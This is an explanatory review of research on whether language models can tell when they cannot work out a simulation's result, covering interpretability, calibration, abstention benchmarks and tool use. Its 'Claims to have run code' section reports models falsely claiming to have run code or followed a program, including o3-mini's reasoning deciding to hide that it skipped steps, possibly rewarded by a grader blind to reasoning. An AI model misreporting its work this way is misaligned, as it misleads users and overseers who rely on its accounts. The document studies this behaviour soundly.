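A cup-shuffling network that has learned only some of the ways to combine two shuffles will get some lists of shuffles right and others wrong. It can abstain on the lists it would get wrong only if something inside it differs between the two kinds of list. Researchers have examined several possible signals: whether the question mentions something familiar, how the model describes its own method, how much confidence it states, and whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

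### Recognising a name

The most detailed evidence on familiarity comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of the network from units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another while the model answered a prompt, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

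When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The traces suggest that this kind of reply is the default, rather than something triggered by ignorance. A group of "can't answer" features switches on whenever the text has the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppress that group and the model answers "Basketball", but nothing suppresses it for Batkin. Without the conversation format, the model continued the sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

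The interventions support this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features for the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them for the Jordan question sometimes made it express doubt.

However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and weakening them enough made the model decline that question too. Apparently, recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible guess.

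The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* notes that Ferrando and others found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It also reports that the model, in Arabic, confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that changing the recognition features still affects its output. The features can evidently work normally even when the model has the fact wrong.

A simulator's name might also suppress a language model's default refusal. Rule 30, the Game of Life and Schelling's model all have a large literature, so a language model that recognises "Rule 30" could attempt an answer even when asked for the number of live cells in row 1,000. This inference is untested, because none of Lindsey and colleagues' examples involves a simulator, and the earlier experiments with disguised games compared accuracy, not abstention. A test would ask for a result beyond the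 model's ability in two prompts, each giving the full rule, one under its famous name and the other under an invented name. If the famous name suppresses refusal, the model should abstain less often when it sees that name, without being right more often.

The evidence for the circuit itself also has limits. Some interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. The decision they traced happens at the first word of the reply, whereas a model in reasoning mode writes a lot before it answers, so it has later chances to find out that it can't finish the calculation.

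### How a model describes its own method

A model's explanation of how it got its answer is poor evidence of whether it ran the simulation, as the same study shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The traces show a different method, with two calculations running in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. No step in the traces corresponds to carrying the 1.

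Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add because training strengthened whatever circuits gave correct sums. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Neither process ensures that the explanation matches the circuits. The model's sum was correct even though its description of the method was false, so a model's description of its method, even one of careful row-by-row work, doesn't establish whether its answer is right.

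In another pair of examples, the model wrote out its work before answering. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the other required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. For the square root, the traces show the model computing that the root of 64 is 8. For the cosine, they show no sign of a calculation, although the model wrote as if it had used a calculator. In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine.

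Lindsey and colleagues then changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the written steps always led to whatever the user had suggested. In the square root problem, the model still got 8. They acknowledge that their method could have missed a real calculation of the cosine. But such a calculation would not easily explain why the answer changed with the user's suggestion, because a cosine doesn't depend on what the user believes.

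A reader can check the steps a model writes out in a simulation, unlike a description of its method such as "I applied the rule carefully to each row." If the model writes rows 6 and 7 of Rule 90 and row 7 follows from row 6, that step is correct, however the network produced it.

### Stated confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and others at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

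Those estimates came from the probabilities the network assigns to its next token. Companies that sell reasoning models usually don't reveal these, so researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Their five question sets included school science, graduate-level science and short factual questions. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence, including for many wrong answers.

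On the three hardest question sets, answers in the high-confidence groups were right much less often than the models' stated confidence implied, which is evidence of poor calibration. The gap was largest for Gemini and o3-mini and smallest for Claude. Confident wrong answers alone wouldn't show poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

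To summarise the gaps, Mei and colleagues used the expected calibration error. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has an error of 5 percentage points if it is right 85% of the time, and 50 points if it is right 40% of the time. Three of the four models came close to this pattern. Their calibration error was larger on question sets where they were less accurate, with a correlation near −1. Claude's correlation was −0.69. These correlations come from only a handful of question sets, so their exact values mean little, but they suggest that confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder.

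More reasoning had mixed effects in the two models that allowed a comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On the graduate-level science questions, moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut the calibration error by 5.5. On the short factual questions, where extra reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error rose by more.

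Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. Average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude when the models wrote more. The same could happen in a simulation if a model starts with a wrong rule, since each new row would be consistent with the one before, but these question sets contain no long simulations.

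For self-review, a fresh copy of the model read the reasoning and estimated how likely the original answer was to be correct, but could not change it. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error. Asking the copy to look for flaws reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, particularly on the short factual questions, but made Claude more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers at 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

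A lower calibration error doesn't prove that the review identified which answers were wrong. An overconfident model would also score better if being asked for flaws lowered its confidence by 20 points on every answer, right or wrong. All four models date from December 2024 to February 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that the problem is more basic. They write that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. All three work for a company that is developing a different kind of model. Their argument would apply equally to a model's answers, which are also generated text and yet are often correct. Whether the stated percentage carries information has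 to be measured, and Claude's smaller gaps show that it can carry some.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Confidence can also come from behaviour, by asking the same question several times. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and others described in *Nature* in 2024. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "two live cells" and "there are 2" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share p of the answers falls in each group, the entropy is

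H = −(sum over groups of p × log₂ p)

H is 0 when all the answers agree and grows as they vary more. The table shows made-up results for ten answers to the question "How many live cells does row 8 of Rule 90 have?"

| What the model does | Ten answers | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 9 four times, 16 three times, 8 twice, 2 once | 1.85 bits |
| Applies the right rule but sometimes slips | 2 seven times, and 1, 3 and 4 once each | 1.36 bits |
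| Applies the right rule without slips | 2 ten times | 0 bits |
| Applies "at least one live neighbour" without slips | 9 ten times | 0 bits |

The method catches arbitrary guesses because they vary from one attempt to the next. It also catches random slips, although the most common answer is still correct in that case. But it can't distinguish between the last two rows, because a model with the wrong rule reaches 9 every time. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones.

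Models may often make consistent errors when answering questions about simulations. Kimi K2.6's near-total failure on two of HalluWorld's gate levels may be an example. If a wrong belief about gates caused the failure, the model's resampled answers would have agreed closely.

Disagreement among a language model's repeated answers can also be misleading. Two correct simulations of Schelling's model can end with different levels of segregation, so a language model that simulated the process faithfully would give varying answers and look uncertain unless the question asked for an average over many runs.

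### Signals that predict errors in video models

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studied a related problem in a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a video from recent frames and an action. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter network on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. Its videos could look smooth but depart from the real dynamics. It sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, ignored the player's action, or put the ball in Pong back into play after a score.

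They tested three warning signals that require no correct answers:

- The network turns its predicted state into an image and then encodes the image again. A large difference between the original state and the new one is a warning.
- The network refines each prediction in several passes. A warning is an estimate that keeps moving in the later passes.
- The network predicts the same frame several times from different random noise. A wide spread is a warning, much as in semantic entropy.

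Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the usual amount of motion in the task. On about 9,000 new clips from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with prediction quality was about 0.8 in absolute value. The signals, which are specific to each prediction, also identified failures better than the network's familiarity with the task as a whole did, as measured by the number of training frames for that task.

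Hansen and Wang argue that the cause is data coverage, or how many training examples lie near the current state and action. Their maps of four tasks show the first signal rising where training data is thin. They also used this signal to choose which new data to collect. On ten unfamiliar tasks, 50 recordings per task chosen this way raised the network's planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 for recordings of experts or human players. Recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.228, so the amount of data mattered less than what it covered. Each score comes from only three attempts per task.

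All the tasks were simulated, and the network was small. The idea is also harder to apply to a language model than it sounds. Thousands of articles about Rule 30 may cover its name, history and appearance without covering row 1,000. The first two signals require access to the network's internals, and the third has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If the network has redrawn the maze with the wrong walls, predictions that start from that maze may agree with each other even though they are wrong.

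### Doubt that the network contains but does not express

A model could also contain a signal that it cannot work out the answer and still give one. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (August 2026) found evidence of this in models that take video as input. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs of cases made with a physics simulator. One case in each pair has an answer, while the other has been changed so that nobody could determine the answer from the video. In some pairs, a wall hides the important event. In others, the video of tumbling dice or a falling ball stops before the outcome, which depends on differences too small to see. The remaining pairs keep the video and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that isn't there.

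Their score requires both correct answers and well-placed restraint:

score = accuracy on answerable cases × (abstention rate on unanswerable cases − abstention rate on answerable cases)

A negative difference counts as zero. A model that always abstains therefore scores 0, as does one that never abstains. The table compares the ordinary prompt with one instructing the model to write "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

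| Model | Accuracy on answerable cases | Abstention on unanswerable cases, ordinary prompt | The same, with the instruction | Score, ordinary prompt | Score, with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 78% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 83% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 64% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 69% | 9% | 57% | 0.057 | 0.388 |
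| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54% | 28% | 39% | 0.142 | 0.155 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of all 16 models with the ordinary prompt. The more accurate models scored lower because they abstained less. One added instruction more than doubled the scores of three of these models, so they must already have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable cases. The instruction helped Qwen3-VL 8B much less, partly because it also made that model abstain on 9% of the answerable cases.

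The models noticed flawed questions much more often than missing evidence. On the dice and falling-ball cases, GPT-5 Pro declined to answer 23.8% of the flawed questions but only 0.4% of the questions about videos that stopped too early. Pramono and colleagues classified answers that models gave to unanswerable cases and found that 87% to 99% of them described something that was not in the video.

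Pramono and colleagues looked for a hidden signal that a case was unanswerable by fitting a probe to the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B on one kind of case and testing it on another. They measured how often the probe ranked an unanswerable case above an answerable one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across the combinations of fitting and test cases, and were similar when the unanswerable cases were limited to those the model had confidently answered. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each combination after seeing the results.

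They also pushed the activations in the "unanswerable" direction. This raised abstention on answerable cases from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The signal can therefore control abstention in this model, but the ordinary prompt seems to block its effect. The block was weaker in Gemma 4 E4B and absent in LLaVA-Video-7B. Because more abstention on answerable cases is not better judgement, the experiment does not show that strengthening the signal would improve the answers.

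Reasoning mode helped some models and hurt others. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate on unanswerable cases by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the kind of case. The reasoning version of a larger Qwen3-VL model abstained less often than the non-reasoning version, although doubts appeared in its written reasoning before about a quarter of the wrong answers examined.

TRAPSBench deals with missing evidence, which limits its relevance to simulations in text. A question about row 1,000 of Rule 30 can include all the necessary information and still be too hard for the model, and a signal for missing evidence may not detect that difficulty. The probes also cover only three small open-weight models and simple simulated scenes, so they don't show whether larger commercial models contain such a signal.

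### What the grading rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why models answer when they could abstain. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks graded this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

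Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the test announces in advance. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the announced level.

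| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | +0.02 | −0.96 | −2.92 | −8.80 |
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

A model's guess at the number of live cells in row 1,000 of Rule 30 might have a 2% chance of being right. Guessing is still worthwhile if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with even the smallest penalty in the table, the model scores better on average by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main existing benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, rather than add more hallucination tests that few developers optimise for.

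They also trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. That result concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't infer from anything else, such as what a particular person ate for lunch. An automaton's rule determines every row, so the result doesn't show that models must be wrong about simulations.

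The grading explanation fits the TRAPSBench results, in which one instruction made models abstain much more often than they had on their own. Pramono and colleagues suggest a similar cause, namely training that rewards fluent, committed reasoning and doesn't penalise speculation. But grading can't be the only influence on a finished model. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default in conversation, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to later training against guessing. Training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules would test the grading explanation more directly than comparing finished models.

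A penalty also works only as well as the model estimates p. If a model behaves as if it were 95% sure but is right 40% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 1.40 points per question. Further training can correct this only if something distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones. If a model applies the right rule to half of its questions and a wrong rule to the other half, with no internal difference between the two, its chance of being right is always 50%. Under a penalty of 3, its best policy is then to abstain on every question, including the half it would have got right.

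Liu and colleagues used the example of the missing Submit button to argue that even well-judged abstention doesn't correct a wrong internal model. A language model with the wrong rule for a gate can learn to stop making claims about the gate and still be unable to find the way through. But for someone who only wants the result of a simulation, "I can't work this out" is far more useful than a confident answer of 9, because it gives them a reason to run the program.

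## Observations of models that can run a simulation

A language model with access to a computer can write a program, run it and read the output instead of predicting it. For row 1,000 of Rule 30, this takes only seconds.

The answer can still be wrong, because the model has to decide to simulate, set up the right system, run it and read the output. Each of these steps can fail even for row 8 of Rule 90, where the correct count is 2:

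- **Deciding.** The model answers 9 from a vague memory of growing triangles and never runs anything.
- **Setting up.** The pattern is 17 cells wide by row 8, but the program has a row of only 16 cells with the ends joined. The two live cells land on the same cell and cancel, so the program prints 0.
- **Running.** The loop stops one step early and the program prints 8, the count for row 7.
- **Reading.** The program prints the whole row correctly, but the model reports its width, 17, instead of the number of live cells.

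The computer applies the rule perfectly in the last three cases. A wrong answer of this kind may also be more convincing than a guess, because it came from actually running a program.

### Deciding whether to simulate

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use a simulator when they have one. They tested nine models that accept images and text on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, walking to a target in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares. On each turn, the model could carry out an action or first try it in a simulator.

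The simulator was a copy of the current environment, so its predictions were accurate. The table shows results for seven of the nine models.

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
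| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. The usage rates imply 684 tasks per model, so a change of 4 points in a single model could be chance. Llama 4 Maverick's drop of 8 points is less likely to be chance, and that model used the simulator in almost every task. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, a difference of only about eight tasks.

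Prediction errors can't explain the losses when the predictions were accurate. Qian and colleagues found that models often got stuck in loops, planning again after each simulation without making progress. They attributed about 15% of the cases to misuse of the predictions, though they relied on GPT-4o to help sort the cases by cause. The models also tended to use the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several options.

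The design of the test may also explain some of the losses. In the paper's procedure, a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, just as a real action does, so a model that tries every move in the simulator first gets only half as many real moves. This could partly explain why success fell even further when the models had to simulate before acting. Success was also lower in tasks with more simulator calls, but hard tasks would lead to both more calls and more failures.

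A second set of tests used questions about pictures, such as how objects are arranged in space. The tool was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced images from the model's written requests. Unlike the copied environments, it could be wrong, and some of its images had visible faults. Vague requests also led to ambiguous images, which misled the model.

GPT-5 never used the video generator, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of questions. The two Llama models used it for about 37%. Average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point for any model. GPT-5's results can't be used to judge whether the tool was useful, since it never used it. Its scores on all four question sets still changed by one point, which shows how much scores can vary even when the tool isn't used.

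Qian and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, and the models they tested are all old now. Their results for the copied environments still show that an accurate simulator isn't enough to improve a model's decisions.

### Writing a simulator that runs and is right

Setting up Rule 90 is easy because the question gives the exact rule. To simulate a falling cloth or a column of smoke, the model has to choose the equations and turn them into a working procedure. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 168 tasks based on 61 computer graphics papers, covering fluids, rigid objects, cloth, hair-like strands and other materials.

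Each task supplied a description of what should happen and code that fixed the shapes, materials, starting positions and cameras. The model had to write the solver, the part of the program that computes each state from the one before. It had no internet access and could not use an existing physics engine.

Jiang and colleagues gave a solver zero if it failed to produce a complete run. Otherwise, its score was the average of two marks out of 100. For the visual mark, GPT-5.6 Sol looked at 20 frames of the resulting video and judged whether the expected events happened. For the physical mark, a program checked the recorded positions, speeds and forces against rules such as conservation of momentum. A solver passed if it scored at least 60, a threshold the researchers chose for illustration.

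| Model | Average score | Tasks with a complete run | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 79% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 17.1 | 38% | 8% |

Even for the two best models, only about half of the solvers that ran also passed. Kimi K2.7 Code submitted a solver for 99% of tasks, but most of those solvers didn't produce a complete run.

In one task, a moving billiard ball sets off a chain of collisions. GPT-5.6 Sol's video received a visual mark of 99.5, but the physical mark was 73.7 because the recorded outside forces didn't account for the change in the balls' total momentum. Either the motion was wrong or the solver recorded the forces incorrectly, and the check can't distinguish between these errors. In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max produced a cloth that looked convincingly draped over an obstacle, but in the recorded positions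 the cloth passed through it.

Physical checks can miss errors that are obvious on video. In a task where wind should spin a turbine, GPT-5.6 Sol's turbine barely moved but got a perfect mark on these checks, because when almost nothing moves, there is almost no momentum or force to get out of balance. An arch of blocks that should have stayed up got nearly the same mark whether it stood or collapsed.

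No correct run existed for comparison, so a pass means that the video looked right and a few chosen laws roughly held, not that the solver's numbers would match a trusted simulator's. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own videos, which could have favoured it. Its visual scores agreed fairly well with human experts' scores across 231 videos (a correlation of 0.73), but that doesn't rule out a small bias towards its own videos.

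Jiang and colleagues also limited debugging. They instructed models to save a complete version early, check that it compiled, and make at most two rounds of corrections, because models otherwise tended to keep working and submit nothing. A model allowed to run its solver, look at the result and fix the solver several times might produce better simulations than these scores suggest.

### Experimenting with a ready-made physics engine

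A model given an existing physics engine no longer has to write the physics code, but it still has to choose what to measure. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models control of MuJoCo, a widely used engine. The models had 26 tools for actions such as pushing objects, reading speeds, moving time forward and adding new objects. They answered questions about 105 scenes from classical mechanics, such as which of two spheres is hollow or how much friction a surface has.

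The researchers mainly compared different limits on the number of turns. They told each model its limit and marked it wrong if it reached the limit without answering.

| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 37.1% | 46.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
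| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% |

More turns greatly improved the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, perhaps partly because they ran out of time less often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra turns give strong models more chances to reconsider a correct answer, but GPT-5.5 got only three more scenes right at its best turn limit than at its worst, so its performance may not have really declined.

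They also conclude that long experimental procedures are the main difficulty. Their evidence is that most models scored below 30% on the 15 standard scenes that involve one physical concept but need more than three steps. However, every model did better on another 15 scenes that need equally long procedures and involve at least two concepts. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 71.7% on these and 25.0% on the single-concept scenes. Something other than the length of the procedure must have made the single-concept scenes hard.

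In one scene, the model has to find the friction between a block and a ramp, which it should do by tilting the ramp until the block slides. DeepSeek R1 never changed the angle. It calculated an answer from the starting positions of the objects and submitted it after two of its five turns.

In a pendulum scene, Qwen 3.5 simulated a tenth of a second, found no movement and used the textbook formula instead. Its answer of 2.843 seconds was close enough to the correct 2.837 to count as right, though the engine had contributed nothing. PhysMent has no condition in which models answer without the engine, so its scores don't show how much the engine helped.

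In other cases, the question and the engine disagree, and it is unclear which one the model should follow. One question gives the mass of a disk as 2 kg, but the disk in the engine has a mass of 3.14 kg. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference, used the engine's value and calculated an energy of 19.6 joules. The answer key has 12.5 joules, based on the stated mass. Chan and colleagues count this as a failure, although they also say that in their benchmark the engine, not a human-written key, determines the correct answer. The task should have specified which value to use when the two conflict.

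A similar problem arose when Kimi K2.5 simulated pushing two blocks with equal force. The scene file had the wrong friction settings, so the low-friction block moved 0.1 metres and the high-friction block moved 4 metres. The model wrote that this contradicted physics, but still gave the simulator's result as its answer. The answer was marked wrong because it described the faulty simulation rather than the system in the question. A surprising output should prompt a check of the set-up, which Kimi K2.5 did not make.

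Some of the other errors were in the marking. In a scene about two ropes, GLM-5 correctly named the rope with more tension, but the answer key gave the number of the weight hanging from it. Chan and colleagues found 150 answers, about 5% of all runs, that their automatic marker had marked wrong only because of wording, rounding or format.

### Reading the output

A simulator can produce far more data than a model can use. A record of a few seconds of pool may include the position and speed of every ball at hundreds of moments, but the player only needs to know that the cue ball hit the 9-ball and the 9-ball bounced off a cushion. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) turned simulation records into short lists of such events.

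For each of three simulated environments, researchers named 12 kinds of event or had a language model suggest them. An automated search then produced small programs to detect each event. It kept programs that gave similar event lists for similar runs and whose events added something new to those already detected.

To test the lists of events, Memery and Subr used three kinds of puzzle: placing a ball so that two objects touch, removing supports at the right times so that an object falls, and choosing a pool shot that pots the 9-ball. A model had up to ten attempts. One version of the test gave it images of what had happened, and the other gave it the starting image and the list of events. These are the results for Qwen3.6 27B.

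| Puzzle | Images only | Events named by people | Events named by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing a ball | 13.2% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| Removing supports | 45.4% | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| Potting the 9-ball | 49.4% | 86.5% | 87.4% |

The event lists helped most in pool, where a few collisions largely explain why a shot failed. Even a 2-billion-parameter model went from 33% to about 70% in pool, although its improvement in the ball-placing puzzle was too small to be sure of. People who watched videos of the simulations also rated event-based summaries as more accurate than image-based ones.

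The experiment shows that the form of the output can matter a great deal even when the simulation stays the same. It compared a list of events only with images, so it doesn't show whether the list works better than the simulator's raw numbers. The special search may not be essential. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the detection programs without it, a slightly weaker model, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, potted the ball in 73% of games, compared with 81% using the programs found by the search and 46% using images.

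An event list can also introduce errors. Memery and Subr found that some detectors gave almost the same output all the time because their speed thresholds were badly chosen. Others treated the distance an object moved between two frames as its speed, even though the time between frames varied. A model that reads "ball collision" in a list can't tell whether a collision took place unless it also checks the underlying record.

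### Claims to have run code

A model can also report a simulation that it never ran. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, reports that a version of OpenAI's o3 frequently claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. Transluce first noticed this in conversations between people and the model, then used another language model to question o3 automatically and searched the resulting conversations for similar claims.

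In a typical case, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that there had been no program.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't do something. Also, o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had found the number, it may have produced the kind of explanation that usually follows such a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying the 1 when its network had added the numbers in another way.

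Halstead and Westover, in an undated post, tested a related kind of false claim. They gave models a short program that finds the factors of 6,340,427 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. The models had to carry out every step themselves and then report whether they had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so a run that skipped no steps would find a factor on the 1,860th division.

OpenAI's o3-mini almost always concluded that the number was prime, but a complete run would have shown that it wasn't. In one conversation, the published summary of the model's reasoning included an acknowledgement that it had skipped steps, followed by a decision to tell the user that it hadn't. Halstead and Westover chose this example because it was unusually blatant, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

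For counts, they used five versions of the request with two other OpenAI models, and collected about 30 replies to each.

| Reply | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admitted not following the program | 60 | 3 |
| Falsely claimed to have followed it | 61 | 123 |
| Neither, or no reply because of a usage limit | 30 | 24 |

By these counts, o1 made a false claim in 82% of cases and o1-preview in 40%. The text of the post gives much lower rates, 27% and 6.7%, which don't match its table. In both sets of numbers, o1's rate is much higher than o1-preview's.

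Their explanation is that part of o1's training used an automated grader that was given the model's answer but not its reasoning. If a user had asked for a particular method, the grader could not check whether the model had used it. Falsely claiming to have used the method would then score higher than admitting it had not. They believe o1-preview did not go through this stage, which would explain why it made fewer false claims. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the grader caused the difference.

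Halstead and Westover also expected false claims to be more common when the model was confident in its answer, but this part of the explanation fits the results less well. With o3-mini, removing a comment that wrongly implied the number was prime led to more honest replies. With o1-preview, however, the versions without the comment produced more false claims than the versions with the strongest hint. Halstead and Westover had also changed the final question about skipped steps, which could account for the difference.

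They also considered whether a request to check thousands of numbers by hand is so unreasonable that the model treats it as a request to pretend. That might explain some of the replies, but the claims would be no more useful to someone who relies on them.

These results all come from OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't give a rate for current systems. A model's claim to have used a code tool is easy to check if the software logs tool calls, but no such log exists for a claim to have worked through 1,860 divisions without a tool.

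### Learning a system by acting in it

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to act, see what changes and work out what to do next. People can solve all the environments.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another.

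A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. It determines what the model receives on each turn, how it sends its actions and how much of its earlier work it keeps. The foundation uses the standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every company's models. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long run. Both results are for the same model on the same day, so the gap of 37 percentage points between them doesn't represent progress over time. With the same harness, the score rose from 0.50% to 62.7%.

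Memory probably matters so much because a model may need a rule many turns after discovering it. Losing its earlier reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b go wrong in the MD5 runs.

In ARC-AGI-3, the environment computes every new state. If the model expects a door to open and it stays shut, the next observation reveals the mistake, and the model can revise its idea of the rule. A model that predicts row 1,000 of an automaton unaided gets no such correction. HalluWorld's in-navigation test gave weaker evidence that this feedback helps.

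GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that a model can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves when it can experiment, which earlier models often failed to do. The score doesn't show how many steps the model could predict correctly without observing the system.
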